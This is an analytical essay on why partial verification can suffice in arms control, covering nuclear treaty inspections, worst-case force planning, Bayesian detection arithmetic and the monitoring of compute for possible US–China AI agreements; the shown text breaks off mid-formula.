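# Why partial verification can suffice: imperfect insight into rivals and worst-case planning in arms control and AI competition

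## What does verification do, and why is it never complete?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy, and verification is how one party judges whether another is keeping the agreement. Much of the experience with verification comes from nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia: the SALT agreements of the 1970s, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, START in 1991 and New START in 2010. The two states have since failed to renew New START, and AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, cites this failure as a reminder that such agreements do not last forever. Researchers have begun to ask whether the same methods could support agreements on artificial intelligence, especially between the United States and China.

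### Monitoring, verification and response

People often use "verification" for three different activities. Monitoring is collecting information about what another party has or does. Verification proper is judging from monitoring and other evidence whether that party is keeping its agreement. The response is what a government does once it concludes that the other side has broken the rules. Ifft (2014), who had served for many years on American negotiating teams, describes monitoring as gathering information and verification as a judgement at the political level in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*.

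An example from *Verification*, Krass's (1985) study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), illustrates the difference. The SALT II treaty barred each side from raising an existing intercontinental missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, by more than 5 per cent. Instruments at the time might establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. Engineers can report that figure, but they cannot say whether a government ought to treat an even chance of a violation as a violation. Krass thought people would agree fairly easily on what such evidence shows, but with far more difficulty on what it means.

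States can also monitor each other extensively and still have no verification. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped each side at 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but its text did not define which warheads counted. The two states still had all the information from their START inspections and data exchanges. Woolf (2011) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that this information could not settle the question of compliance, because each side declared the number it wished to count and neither could confirm the other's figure.

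A government that finds a violation must then decide how to respond. It can raise the matter privately, take it to a commission set up by the treaty, build up its own forces to offset the other side's gain, or leave the treaty. Ifft considers response probably the weakest part of the whole process and points to North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Woolf reports that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s argued that the United States would lack either the forces or the political will to respond to Soviet cheating. If they were right, better satellites would not have made the treaties more useful.

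### What each kind of monitoring shows and misses

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars, listening stations and other tools for monitoring another state from outside its territory. They show large objects and activities, such as missile silos, bombers and test flights, but miss most of what happens under a roof or inside a missile. The United States and Russia would run them even without a treaty because they supply basic military intelligence. The parties to the SALT agreements relied almost entirely on them for verification and promised not to interfere with them.

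In a data exchange, each side gives the other a list of its weapons, usually with their numbers, types and locations, and reports later changes. The list includes only the weapons that a side chooses to declare. By the time Ifft wrote, three years after New START took effect, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 3,000 such notifications.

In an on-site inspection, inspectors from the other side or an international body visit a site under agreed rules. They can count the warheads on a missile, which a satellite can photograph only from outside, but they miss anything at places or times the rules don't cover. New START allowed each side up to ten inspections a year at sites with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with non-deployed ones.

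These tools work better together than separately. A state that leaves a missile off its list has to keep it away from every declared base, where inspectors might count it, and hide it from satellites while moving, storing and maintaining it. This requires new or altered buildings. Woolf notes that concealment raises the cost of cheating and may also make the cheater less confident in the hidden weapons, because its forces cannot handle them in the normal way.

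Undeclared sites remain hard to verify. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of nuclear verification and found that the older safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to reveal undeclared ones. Violations sometimes came to light in other ways. A dissident group exposed Iran's secret uranium enrichment, and the illegal Soviet anthrax programme was discovered after a leak killed people living nearby. Baker also found that every weapon programme the safeguards had missed was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb, and that the strongest systems, which came later, have no known major failures. The record of these later systems is encouraging but somewhat weak evidence, because states made only a few known attempts to cheat under them and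 a violation that nobody noticed would not appear in the record.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Partial verification can miss some violations or leave some activities unseen. In practice all verification is partial, partly because nobody can prove that something is absent from a whole country. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq had virtually unlimited access, but they still took a long time to convince people that no Scud missiles were left. A Scud is large, as Ifft remarks, and a nuclear warhead is much easier to hide. States also restrict access, because an inspector who can confirm compliance may also learn military secrets.

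Verification would have a further limit even with unrestricted access, because innocent events can resemble violations. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that when Washington and Moscow tried to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Suppose a rival has signed such a ban but carries out two secret tests in a year when its territory also has 200 earthquakes of a suspicious size (the figures are invented). Analysts score every tremor by how closely it resembles an explosion and raise an alarm when the score exceeds some threshold.

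If the analysts set the threshold low, they might catch 90 per cent of tests but also flag 10 per cent of earthquakes. They will probably catch both of the year's tests, along with about 20 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. With a high threshold, they might flag just 1 per cent of earthquakes but catch only 50 per cent of tests. That would mean about two false alarms in the year and, on average, one missed test. Moving the threshold can reduce either missed violations or false alarms, but reducing both requires more information, for instance from a better seismometer or the right to visit the site.

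Describing a verification system therefore takes two numbers, the chance of an alarm when there is a violation and the chance of an alarm when there is none. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, criticises an American rating scale that used only the first. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, explained in 1979 that "high confidence" on this scale meant a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation. A government could earn a perfect score by declaring a violation on any evidence at all, but its treaty would soon collapse.

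How strongly an alarm suggests cheating also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. If the rival in the example had carried out no tests, the low threshold would still have produced its 20 alarms, all of them false. Two analysts can reason correctly from the same tremor to opposite conclusions if one thinks the rival is honest and the other thinks it habitually cheats. O'Neill concludes that better monitoring can sometimes leave the observer less certain after a suspicious signal than the old system would have. A rival that knows monitoring has improved has less reason to cheat, so the observer has more reason to presume it innocent when the signal arrives. Officials of the Reagan administration had asked for verification that kept ambiguity to a minimum. On O'Neill's model this was the wrong goal, because the system that leaves more doubt after an alarm may prevent more violations.

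None of this tells a government how much doubt to accept, and official standards of sufficiency have shifted with the politics of the day.

### Worst-case planning and the security dilemma

Remaining doubt matters because military planners plan for the worst case, sizing their forces against the most dangerous rival force they cannot exclude rather than the most likely one. If the evidence points to 100 enemy missiles but leaves room for 300, the worst-case planner prepares for 300. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, stated the principle in a San Francisco speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967): "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case." He did not believe that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy America's retaliatory forces in a surprise attack, but he added that the question was in a sense irrelevant, because the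 United States would keep its own forces strong enough whatever Moscow intended.

A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and lead them to respond. The best-known treatment of the idea is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, in which the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size was bound to threaten any state with a coast to raid or overseas trade to lose, largely regardless of what Britain wanted.

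Worst-case planning contributes to this process. If a state arms against 300 missiles when its rival has 100, the rival will see more forces than its own actions can explain. The rival may then conclude that the state is preparing to attack, and build more weapons in response.

### Why AI proposals concentrate on compute

Most of what goes into an AI system is hard to monitor from outside. Software, data and training methods are files that a laboratory can copy and keep anywhere. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is easier to monitor because it requires physical equipment. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity and needs cooling and fast internal networks. The chips come from a concentrated supply chain. For these reasons, Daley calls monitoring compute the most straightforward form of verifiable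 limit on advanced AI, and adds that operators could be required to produce logs of how they used their machines.

The IAEA focuses on uranium and plutonium in nuclear verification because obtaining weapons-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, and because both elements are rare and give off radiation. Baker sees a similar opportunity to verify AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, and argues that, with enough preparation, the problems would be no worse than ones that states managed in the nuclear case. That preparation is considerable and includes inspection methods that protect private data, which still need research. Chips also emit no radiation, so a hidden stock of them has no comparable signature.

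Compute is an imperfect proxy for what models can do, which is what governments worry about. The same cluster may serve a chatbot company one day and an intelligence agency the next. Better training methods get more capability from the same number of chips, so a run below an agreed threshold may eventually produce the kind of system the threshold was meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities by reasoning longer when they are in use, with no new training run to observe. Daley accepts all this and treats compute as a warning indicator whose definition the parties would have to keep revising.

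### Two claims

Partial verification can be enough for two reasons. Planners prepare for the worst case they cannot rule out, so monitoring that makes the most alarming possibilities unlikely can reassure them even if much stays hidden. Small violations rarely change the military balance, so an agreement can be worth having if each side would detect large ones in time to respond.

Either claim could be true without the other. According to the claim about planning, partial insight helps even without a treaty. Satellites operate either way, and planners can use what they show to rule out some of the forces a rival might have. Part of the reasoning comes from Jervis, who argues that states with a margin of time and error need not match every weapon others acquire, because they can wait for clearer signs of danger. In his account, that margin comes mainly from being hard to conquer, whether because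 of size, geography or secure forces. Early warning can widen the margin but probably cannot create one for a state that a single surprise attack would defeat. Planners may also become less cautious for reasons unrelated to monitoring. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that the United States no longer sized its forces against the Russian threat, crediting the changed relationship between the two countries.

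Partial verification can arguably make a treaty better for both sides than no treaty. Jervis argues that inspection can never guarantee a rival's future intentions, but it relieves immediate worries and warns of coming dangers, which makes it safer to cooperate now. Krass reached a compatible view from the history of negotiations, and the concluding chapter of SIPRI's *Verification* describes verification as an important deterrent to secret violations of military significance. But Jervis is writing about states that are ready to cooperate if they expect the other to do so, and Daley warns that verification cannot create a common interest in restraint where there is none.

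The test ban that Washington and Moscow signed in 1963 was verifiable because it covered only explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which both sides could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, for which they had failed to agree on inspections. But the treaty had no provision for collecting information about military forces, so Soviet compliance didn't help American planners estimate how many Soviet missiles to prepare for.

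## Why does uncertainty push states to plan for the worst?

American planners needed an estimate of future Soviet missiles because the weapons they ordered would not enter service for years. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, from September 1961, put the lead time for a Minuteman missile in an underground silo at about 26 months, even after a planned expansion of the factories. McNamara believed that the Soviet Union had between 25 and 50 working launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and expected it to have 200 to 400 of the missiles by mid-1964. The most pessimistic estimate, from the Air Force, was about 850. McNamara called the size of the future Soviet force intrinsically uncertain, since Soviet leaders might not have decided yet and American choices would influence them. Satellite photographs could not remove this uncertainty,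 because they could not show decisions that had yet to be made.

McNamara recommended forces that would give the United States about 850 ICBMs by mid-1964, enough to match even the Air Force's figure for the Soviet force. He had other reasons for the number, including a long list of Soviet targets, but he clearly wanted to be safe if the pessimists were right. He did not recommend buying more missiles in advance in case the Soviet force grew even larger, because he was confident that the United States would find out in time to expand its own programme. As a hedge, he was also raising Minuteman production capacity to over 60 a month.

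### Too few or too many

Planners usually fear having too few weapons more than having too many, because a surplus wastes money while a shortfall might invite an attack or lose a war. In December 1962 McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the requirement for strategic forces, double it and buy that amount, because the country could not risk having too few. Michael Krepon quotes the exchange in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). Kennedy said the same day that the existing submarines, aircraft and missiles seemed sufficient for deterrence and that he did not quite see why the country was building so many, according to the transcript in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962).

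A simple rule, which retailers also use to decide how much perishable stock to order, shows how far the fear of a shortfall should push the planner. Suppose the planner wants to match the rival's force, R, but has to choose its own force, F, before learning what R is. Each missile short of R costs c_u, and each missile beyond R costs c_o. The planner has F missiles on order and considers adding one more. If the rival will have more than F, the extra missile removes one unit of shortfall and saves c_u. If the rival will have F or fewer, it is surplus and costs c_o. Adding it is worthwhile as long as

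c_u × P(R > F) is greater than c_o × P(R ≤ F).

The planner should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens when

P(R ≤ F) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

If a shortfall and a surplus are equally harmful, the planner chooses a force with an even chance of being large enough to match the rival's. If a shortfall is 19 times as harmful as a surplus, the planner chooses a larger force, one with a 95 per cent chance of being enough.

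Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60 per cent chance the rival has 50 missiles, a 30 per cent chance it has 200, and a 10 per cent chance it has 800. The expected number is 170. A force of 200 would be enough in 90 per cent of cases, but the planner wants 95 per cent and so prepares for 800. The table gives the average penalty for four choices, counting each surplus missile as 1 and each missing one as 19.

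| Force chosen | Average shortfall | Average surplus | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 120 | 0 | 2,280 |
| 170 | 72 | 72 | 1,440 |
| 200 | 60 | 90 | 1,230 |
| 800 | 0 | 630 | 630 |

In this example, the planner believes, perhaps correctly, that the rival most likely has 50 missiles, so buying 800 will probably leave the planner with 750 too many. Buying 800 is still the cheapest choice on average because it removes the one-in-ten chance of being 600 or more missiles short. A planner can make this choice without being hostile or misinformed.

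The answer depends on the cost ratio. At 5 to 1, the planner needs only about an 83 per cent chance of having enough and would stop at 200. Above 9 to 1, 800 becomes the best choice. Monitoring that cut the 10 per cent probability to below 5 per cent would also change the plan. The rule does not require planners to prepare for everything they can imagine. Moving one percentage point of probability from 800 missiles to 5,000 would leave the choice at 800, which is roughly what McNamara meant by a worst *plausible* case. But the rule treats every missing missile as equally harmful. If a large gap would expose a state to a disarming attack, the last few hundred missing missiles matter far more than the first few, and the planner has reason to insure against less likely threats as well.

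A surplus can therefore result from sound planning. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* recalls that many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a Nazi bomb. There was no German bomb to race, because Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. The article still judges that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. It adds that better intelligence could have freed vast resources for the rest of the war effort and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons.

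Military officials still describe their planning in these terms. General Kevin Chilton, then head of United States Strategic Command, told the Senate that without New START's verification his planners would have to fall back on worst-case analyses of the forces they needed (*Statement of General Kevin P. Chilton*, 2010). He had a reason to stress the danger, because he was urging the Senate to approve the treaty, but he was also responsible for planning nuclear operations.

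### How two cautious planners push each other upward

The rule takes the rival's force as given, but the rival has planners too. Suppose two states have 50 missiles each, and each estimates the other's force as in the example above. Both order enough missiles to reach 800. A few years later, each discovers that its rival has 800, the case it had rated at one in ten, and concludes that it was wise to prepare. Each knows its own buildup was a precaution, but it faces a rival with 16 times as many missiles as before.

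Both states then have to plan for the next few years. If each sees more than a 5 per cent chance that its rival will grow by a quarter before new orders arrive, both will aim for 1,000, then 1,250, then about 1,560. At every step they are equal, as they were with 50 each, but they have spent much more. The buildup slows if either side becomes confident that the other has stopped, or if the money runs out.

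McNamara described such a process in his 1967 speech. He argued that a build-up by either side, or even a realistic prospect of one, was bound to trigger a reaction, whatever the two governments intended. "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race," he said. For example, he expected that if the United States built a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, Moscow would add enough offensive missiles to cancel the advantage. He nevertheless used the speech to announce a thinner system, directed at China, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records.

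McNamara's view had probably changed less since the early 1960s than Arms Control Wonk suggests. In 1961 he had already rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because Moscow would find it intolerable and an arms race might follow. By 1967 he could also see that years of cautious buying had given American forces on alert more than 2,200 nuclear weapons. He calculated that 400 of them, if delivered, would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

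George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had served on defence science panels, wrote in 1969 that no one could curtail the arms race without reducing uncertainty about the adversary's intentions and capabilities.

### When the dilemma is severe

Jervis's article on the security dilemma explains why some cautious rivals can live with uncertainty while others end up in a spiral. He treats the choice between restraint and arming as a game with four outcomes: both sides hold back, both arm, or either side arms alone. He thinks the dilemma is driven mainly by the fear of holding back while the other side arms. In the planning rule, this fear appears as c_u, the cost of a shortfall.

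Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait until an aggressor showed its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so waiting might have been fatal. It claimed a right to interfere in smaller states' affairs, and this threatened those states. A British planner could have used a much lower ratio of c_u to c_o than an Austrian one.

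He adds two conditions about weapons. The dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, because a state can protect itself without matching everything its rival builds. It is also milder when defensive forces look different from offensive ones, because a state can then arm without alarming its neighbours. It is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of force apart. Long-range missiles fit this description if they stand in the open, because whichever side fires first can destroy the other's. Missiles in hardened silos or submarines are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so falling behind in numbers is less dangerous. McNamara similarly wrote in 1961 that even a three-to-one lead in ICBMs would be inadequate if the missiles were unprotected and close together.

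How a state would respond to seeing its rival hold back also depends on its preferences. In a Stag Hunt, both sides like mutual restraint best and arm only because they fear the other will, so evidence of restraint removes the reason to arm. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does best by arming while the other holds back, so the same evidence might tempt it to take advantage. Cooperation then depends on the two sides facing the same choice repeatedly, so that cheating today leads to losses later.

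Planners can also leave mutual restraint out of their calculations. In a 1903 British army memorandum about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, W. G. Nicholson compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, only Russia built one, or both did. He concluded that Britain should build, since it would be much worse off if Russia alone had a railway. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the case in which neither country built one.

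### Did planners really overestimate the threat?

In the popular version of McNamara's theory, the United States always expected more Soviet weapons than appeared, and built accordingly. The best-known example was the missile gap, a nonexistent Soviet lead in ICBMs that Americans feared around 1960. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought people had generalised from this one error. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missiles and bombers, taken from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements between 1962 and 1972, with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the predicted dates.

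Each prediction gave a low and a high figure. The midpoint exceeded the actual number in only 2 of the 51 cases, and even the high figure did so in only 9. For ICBMs, the midpoint averaged about two-thirds of the real number. Wohlstetter thought this made the forecasts look better than they were, because many of the missiles they predicted were already in place or visibly under construction. When he counted only the growth forecasters had to foresee, the Soviet ICBM force grew on average three times as much as the midpoint implied. He suggested that embarrassment over the missile gap had led forecasters to lower their later estimates. Many Americans also believed that a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that there was no sign that the Soviet Union was seeking a strategic nuclear force as large as the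 American one.

These figures refute the claim that the United States always overestimated its rival, but they are weaker evidence against worst-case planning. A government can plan for the worst case it thinks possible and still underestimate its rival. McNamara had already planned in 1961 for a Soviet force of up to 850 ICBMs, and by Wohlstetter's account the Soviet Union had only about 200 in 1964–65. When the forecasts then fell short, the United States already had, or would soon have, the large force it had ordered earlier. The forecasts also cannot show why the Soviet force grew so quickly afterwards. Moscow may have been responding to the American build-up a few years late or following its own plan.

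Forecasts later erred toward overestimation again. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year by the mid-1970s, and some intelligence projections put the total as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Many Americans feared that these missiles would soon be able to destroy most US silo-based missiles. The paper concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do. Since there were large errors in both directions, better information would sometimes have brought bad news.

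Wohlstetter's more fundamental objection, in *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), the second part of his article, was that a government which expects a larger threat may well do less about it. McNamara decided against a heavy missile defence of American cities because he expected the Soviet Union to be able to overwhelm it. In the 1950s the United States had spent heavily on defending the continent, partly because influential studies underestimated the threat by assuming that the country would not face ICBMs before the late 1960s.

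Wohlstetter also mocked calculations with no upper limit. In 1958, a National Planning Association study group had supposed that the Soviet Union might need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million missiles to destroy those. Wohlstetter noted that this would have cost more than America's national product. Long before that point, other uses of the money would have seemed more important. In the planning rule, this means that c_o rises as the force grows, until the planner accepts some risk of a shortfall. Wohlstetter found that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply from its 1956–61 level. His argument refutes the idea that the spiral must continue without end, but there can still be upward pressure within a budget, and a state may buy several times as much as its best estimate of the threat would justify.

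### Politics and Soviet factories

The strategist Colin Gray objected that theorists of action and reaction had confused a symptom with its cause. Gray (1982) argued in *Understanding the Arms Race* that geopolitical and ideological antagonism drove the superpowers' rivalry, while inertia and bureaucratic politics shaped particular Soviet programmes. Soviet defence planning followed the economy's five-year cycle and could not respond quickly to each American weapon. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense from 1977 to 1981, expressed American frustration when he said that the Soviets built up whether the United States built up or slowed down.

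Later work gives Gray some support. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment that attributed the growth in Soviet numbers mainly to a defence industry that needed steady production. They found no evidence that American restraint had led others to hold back. They were defending American nuclear modernisation and relied partly on interviews with former officials, but they also quote an official Pentagon history by Ernest May and fellow historians, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping claims about both Soviet designs and action and reaction.

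Gray accepted that the two sides reacted to each other. He thought large changes in American defence spending eventually affected Soviet spending, and that Soviet forces adapted their tactics to specific American weapons. But he denied that each major programme provoked a matching one. This is a serious problem for the example with two planners, in which each side answers the other's missiles with missiles of its own. If Soviet factories would have kept producing anyway, a better-informed and less fearful America would not have slowed them. But the planning rule applies to one government at a time. American planners who could rule out the possibility of 800 Soviet missiles would have had reason to buy fewer of their own, whatever was driving Soviet production.

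Gray's view also implies that better information may not end a rivalry. If two states want incompatible things, each may want more weapons than the other even when both know exactly how many the other has. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply this reasoning to the United States and China in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that the two countries compete over AI because they want different world orders, and that Beijing would cheat on any agreement. The two countries' political disagreement is real, but it does not determine how much each invests out of fear of what the other might have.

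### Budgets and rival services

Another explanation is domestic. A military service may ask for more weapons because it wants a larger budget or a bigger role, and point to the enemy to justify the request. The recommendations McNamara received in 1961 suggest this. The Air Force wanted to buy 600 Minuteman missiles in the next budget and none of the Navy's Polaris missiles. The Navy wanted 160 Polaris and at most 100 Minuteman missiles. Both services faced the same uncertainty about the Soviet Union, so uncertainty alone cannot explain why each preferred its own weapons.

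McNamara calculated that the Air Force and Navy plans would cost nearly $10 billion more than his own over five years and destroy very few additional targets. He rejected them, but the argument within the government continued. Later that autumn, Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that the services thought McNamara's strategic programme too small, while a number of Kennedy's staff thought it too big. By the 1967 speech, McNamara saw such pressures as a force in their own right, part of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. Once a weapon worked, he said, people in many places pressed the government to buy far more of it than it prudently needed.

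Wohlstetter accepted that bureaucratic interests mattered but doubted they would always raise spending. Other departments compete for the same money, some officials are responsible for cutting budgets, and large organisations often resist new weapons. Competition between services explains the mix of weapons better than it explains the total.

Self-interest also works alongside uncertainty. In 1961 the highest estimate of future Soviet ICBMs came from the Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs. Whether or not self-interest influenced the estimate, nobody could yet rule out that many Soviet missiles, which made a large Minuteman force easier to justify. Firm evidence of a smaller Soviet programme would have weakened the Air Force's case for 600 more missiles, but it would not have increased the Air Force's support for submarines.

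## How can a limited view rule out the worst possibilities?

The planner in the earlier example ordered 800 missiles because there was a one-in-ten chance that its rival had that many, and it wanted a 95 per cent chance of having enough. Suppose that new satellites show that the rival cannot have 800 missiles but reveal nothing else. The chance that the rival has 50 missiles rises from 60 to 67 per cent, and the chance that it has 200 rises from 30 to 33 per cent. A force of 200 is now sure to be enough, so the planner orders 200 instead of 800. It still does not know whether the rival has 50 or 200, and it will probably end up with four times as many missiles as its rival.

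The remaining ignorance leads to fairly few unneeded missiles. Monitoring that showed only whether the rival had 800 missiles would cut the average surplus in the example from 630 missiles to 90, and perfect knowledge of the rival's force would eliminate only those last 90. Information about the smaller forces helps much less by itself. If the satellites could tell 50 from 200 but left a one-in-ten chance of 800, the planner would still order 800.

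Large forces are also usually easier to detect. If analysts had one chance in 500 of noticing any particular missile, they would have about a 10 per cent chance of noticing at least one from a force of 50, 33 per cent from a force of 200 and 80 per cent from a force of 800. This assumes that each missile escapes notice independently. In practice, missiles share factories, bases and crews, so analysts may find hundreds in one photograph or miss hundreds because of one good method of concealment.

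### How good the monitoring has to be

Satellites can rarely rule out a force completely, but the planner only needs the chance of 800 missiles to fall below 5 per cent. The planner initially puts that chance at 10 per cent, so among 1,000 such rivals, 100 would have 800 missiles and 900 would have fewer. Monitoring exposes an 800-missile force 53 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, so it would expose 53 of the 100 large forces and miss 47. It would also find nothing in the other 900 cases. Of the 947 rivals with a clean result, 47 would have 800 missiles, which is just under 5 per cent.

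Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. If p is the probability of the large force beforehand and d is the detection probability, then

P(800 | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

The planner can tolerate a probability of c_o / (c_u + c_o), where c_u is the cost of a missing missile and c_o the cost of a surplus one. Setting the two equal and solving for the chance of a miss gives

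1 − d = [(1 − p) / p] ÷ (c_u / c_o).

The largest tolerable chance of missing the large force is thus the odds against that force divided by the cost ratio. In the example, the odds are 9 to 1 and the cost ratio is 19, so the limit is 9/19, or about 47 per cent. Monitoring that would detect the large force only 53 per cent of the time can therefore cut the order by three quarters.

This result depends on the stakes and on how suspicious the planner was to begin with.

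| Harm of a missing missile relative to a surplus one | Detection probability needed if 800 began at 10% | Detection probability needed if 800 began at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 53% | 88% |
| 99 to 1 | 91% | 98% |
| 999 to 1 | 99% | 99.8% |

If 800 missiles would let the rival carry out a disarming attack, a ratio of 999 to 1 may be reasonable. At that ratio, mediocre monitoring does not change the order of 800. Partial insight helps most when a state could survive being wrong, as Jervis's argument about margins of safety would suggest.

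False alarms make the task somewhat harder. If the monitoring also raised an alarm in 10 per cent of the cases in which the rival had fewer than 800 missiles, it would need to detect an arsenal of 800 about 57 per cent of the time for a clean result to be reassuring enough. An alarm would raise the probability that the rival had 800 from 10 per cent to about 39 per cent. Unless someone could investigate the alarm first, the planner would order 800 about one time in ten when the rival had only 50 or 200.

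Planners seldom know d precisely, because nobody can measure how often satellites miss hidden forces without knowing how many there were. Estimating d is easier when inspectors check items that a state has declared. Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence*, developed a Bayesian framework to quantify how much confidence inspectors should have in their counts.

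### Random inspection

Inspectors who check only a few items can still learn a good deal about the rest, provided they choose at random. Let f be the share of items in violation. One random inspection misses the violation with probability 1 − f, and n inspections all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of items in violation | Chance of detection with 10 inspections | Chance of detection with 50 inspections |
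|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | almost 100% |

Ten inspections will probably miss a small violation but almost certainly find a large one. If a planner thought there was a 10 per cent chance that 30 per cent of the rival's items violated the rules, ten clean inspections would lower that chance to about 0.3 per cent. If the suspected violation involved 5 per cent of items, the same result would lower the chance only to about 6 per cent.

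The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they look at. If they recognised only half, their chance of finding the 5 per cent violation in ten inspections would drop from 40 per cent to 22. Inspectors also need a list to choose from. North Korea has reportedly resisted giving a full declaration of its nuclear programme because an enemy could use the list to pick bombing targets. The Arms Control Association's *Probabilistic Verification* cites this resistance as a reason to look for a new approach to verification there.

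A single item must also be enough to reveal the violation. This is simple under a total ban, because any example breaks the rule, and Krass, in a study for SIPRI, judged total bans preferable to numerical limits for verification. Under a numerical limit, one missile cannot show that a country has too many. New START addressed this by requiring each side to declare how many warheads every missile carried.

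### What New START's inspectors could sample

The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) calls the treaty's ten yearly inspections at sites with deployed weapons "Type One" and the other eight "Type Two". The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an official American guide to the treaty, describes how a Type One inspection worked. The inspectors had four hours after landing to name the base they wanted to see. The host then had one hour to restrict the movement of missiles there and stop work on their warheads. When the inspectors arrived, their escorts gave them a written list of the warheads on each missile, and the team leader picked one missile for a warhead count. The host could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them.

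The host had to give a figure for every missile before it learned which one the inspectors would choose, so they might discover any false figure. But inspectors visiting a missile base could count the warheads on only one deployed missile (at an air base, they could check up to three bombers), and neither side could inspect more than two bases twice in a year.

Senator Bond, then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, objected in 2010 that ten warhead inspections covered only 2 to 3 per cent of the Russian force. He concluded that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* answered that he had misunderstood both statistics and the purpose of the inspections. The formula supports this answer for large violations. The chance of finding a violation depends on how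 many missiles inspectors check and what share of the missiles are overloaded, but hardly at all on what fraction of the force they check. Pollsters can survey a large country with a small sample for the same reason.

Suppose Russia had 400 deployed missiles, roughly what Bond's percentage implies, and secretly put three extra warheads on some of them. If it overloaded 120 missiles, it would add 360 warheads, nearly a quarter of the limit, and ten random counts would have a 97 per cent chance of revealing the violation. If it overloaded 20, it would add 60 warheads, about 4 per cent of the limit, and the chance would fall to 40 per cent. Five years of inspections would raise that to 92 per cent, but only if the extra warheads stayed in place throughout. Bond was therefore right that inspectors could not establish that Russia had 1,550 warheads rather than 1,610. The Federation of American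 Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads during parts of 2024. Ten random counts would probably miss such a small excess.

Bond also objected to New START's rules for counting warheads. Under START, the earlier treaty, each missile of a given type counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, even if it carried fewer. New START let any missile carry any number. The Federation of American Scientists thought Bond preferred the older rule because it was a better measure of the worst case. It called this a valid objection, but replied that most nuclear planners would rather have a direct count of warheads than an exact count of launchers.

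If each of 400 missiles can hold at most six warheads (an invented figure), together they can carry no more than 2,400, however the rival loads them. Planners can therefore use satellites and data exchanges that establish the number of missiles to set an upper limit on the threat, and inspections to learn how far below that limit the rival is. New START also capped launchers and bombers at 800, including non-deployed ones, to restrict breakout, according to the official American guide.

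The number of sites also matters. START allowed 28 inspections a year across 70 sites, while New START allowed 18 across 35. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the newer system was at least as thorough, because one Type One inspection could verify data that had previously required two inspections.

### Deterring a violation

Monitoring can also influence what a rival builds in the first place. Suppose a state would gain G from a violation that nobody detected and lose L from one that the other side discovered. It does better to comply when

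d × L > (1 − d) × G,

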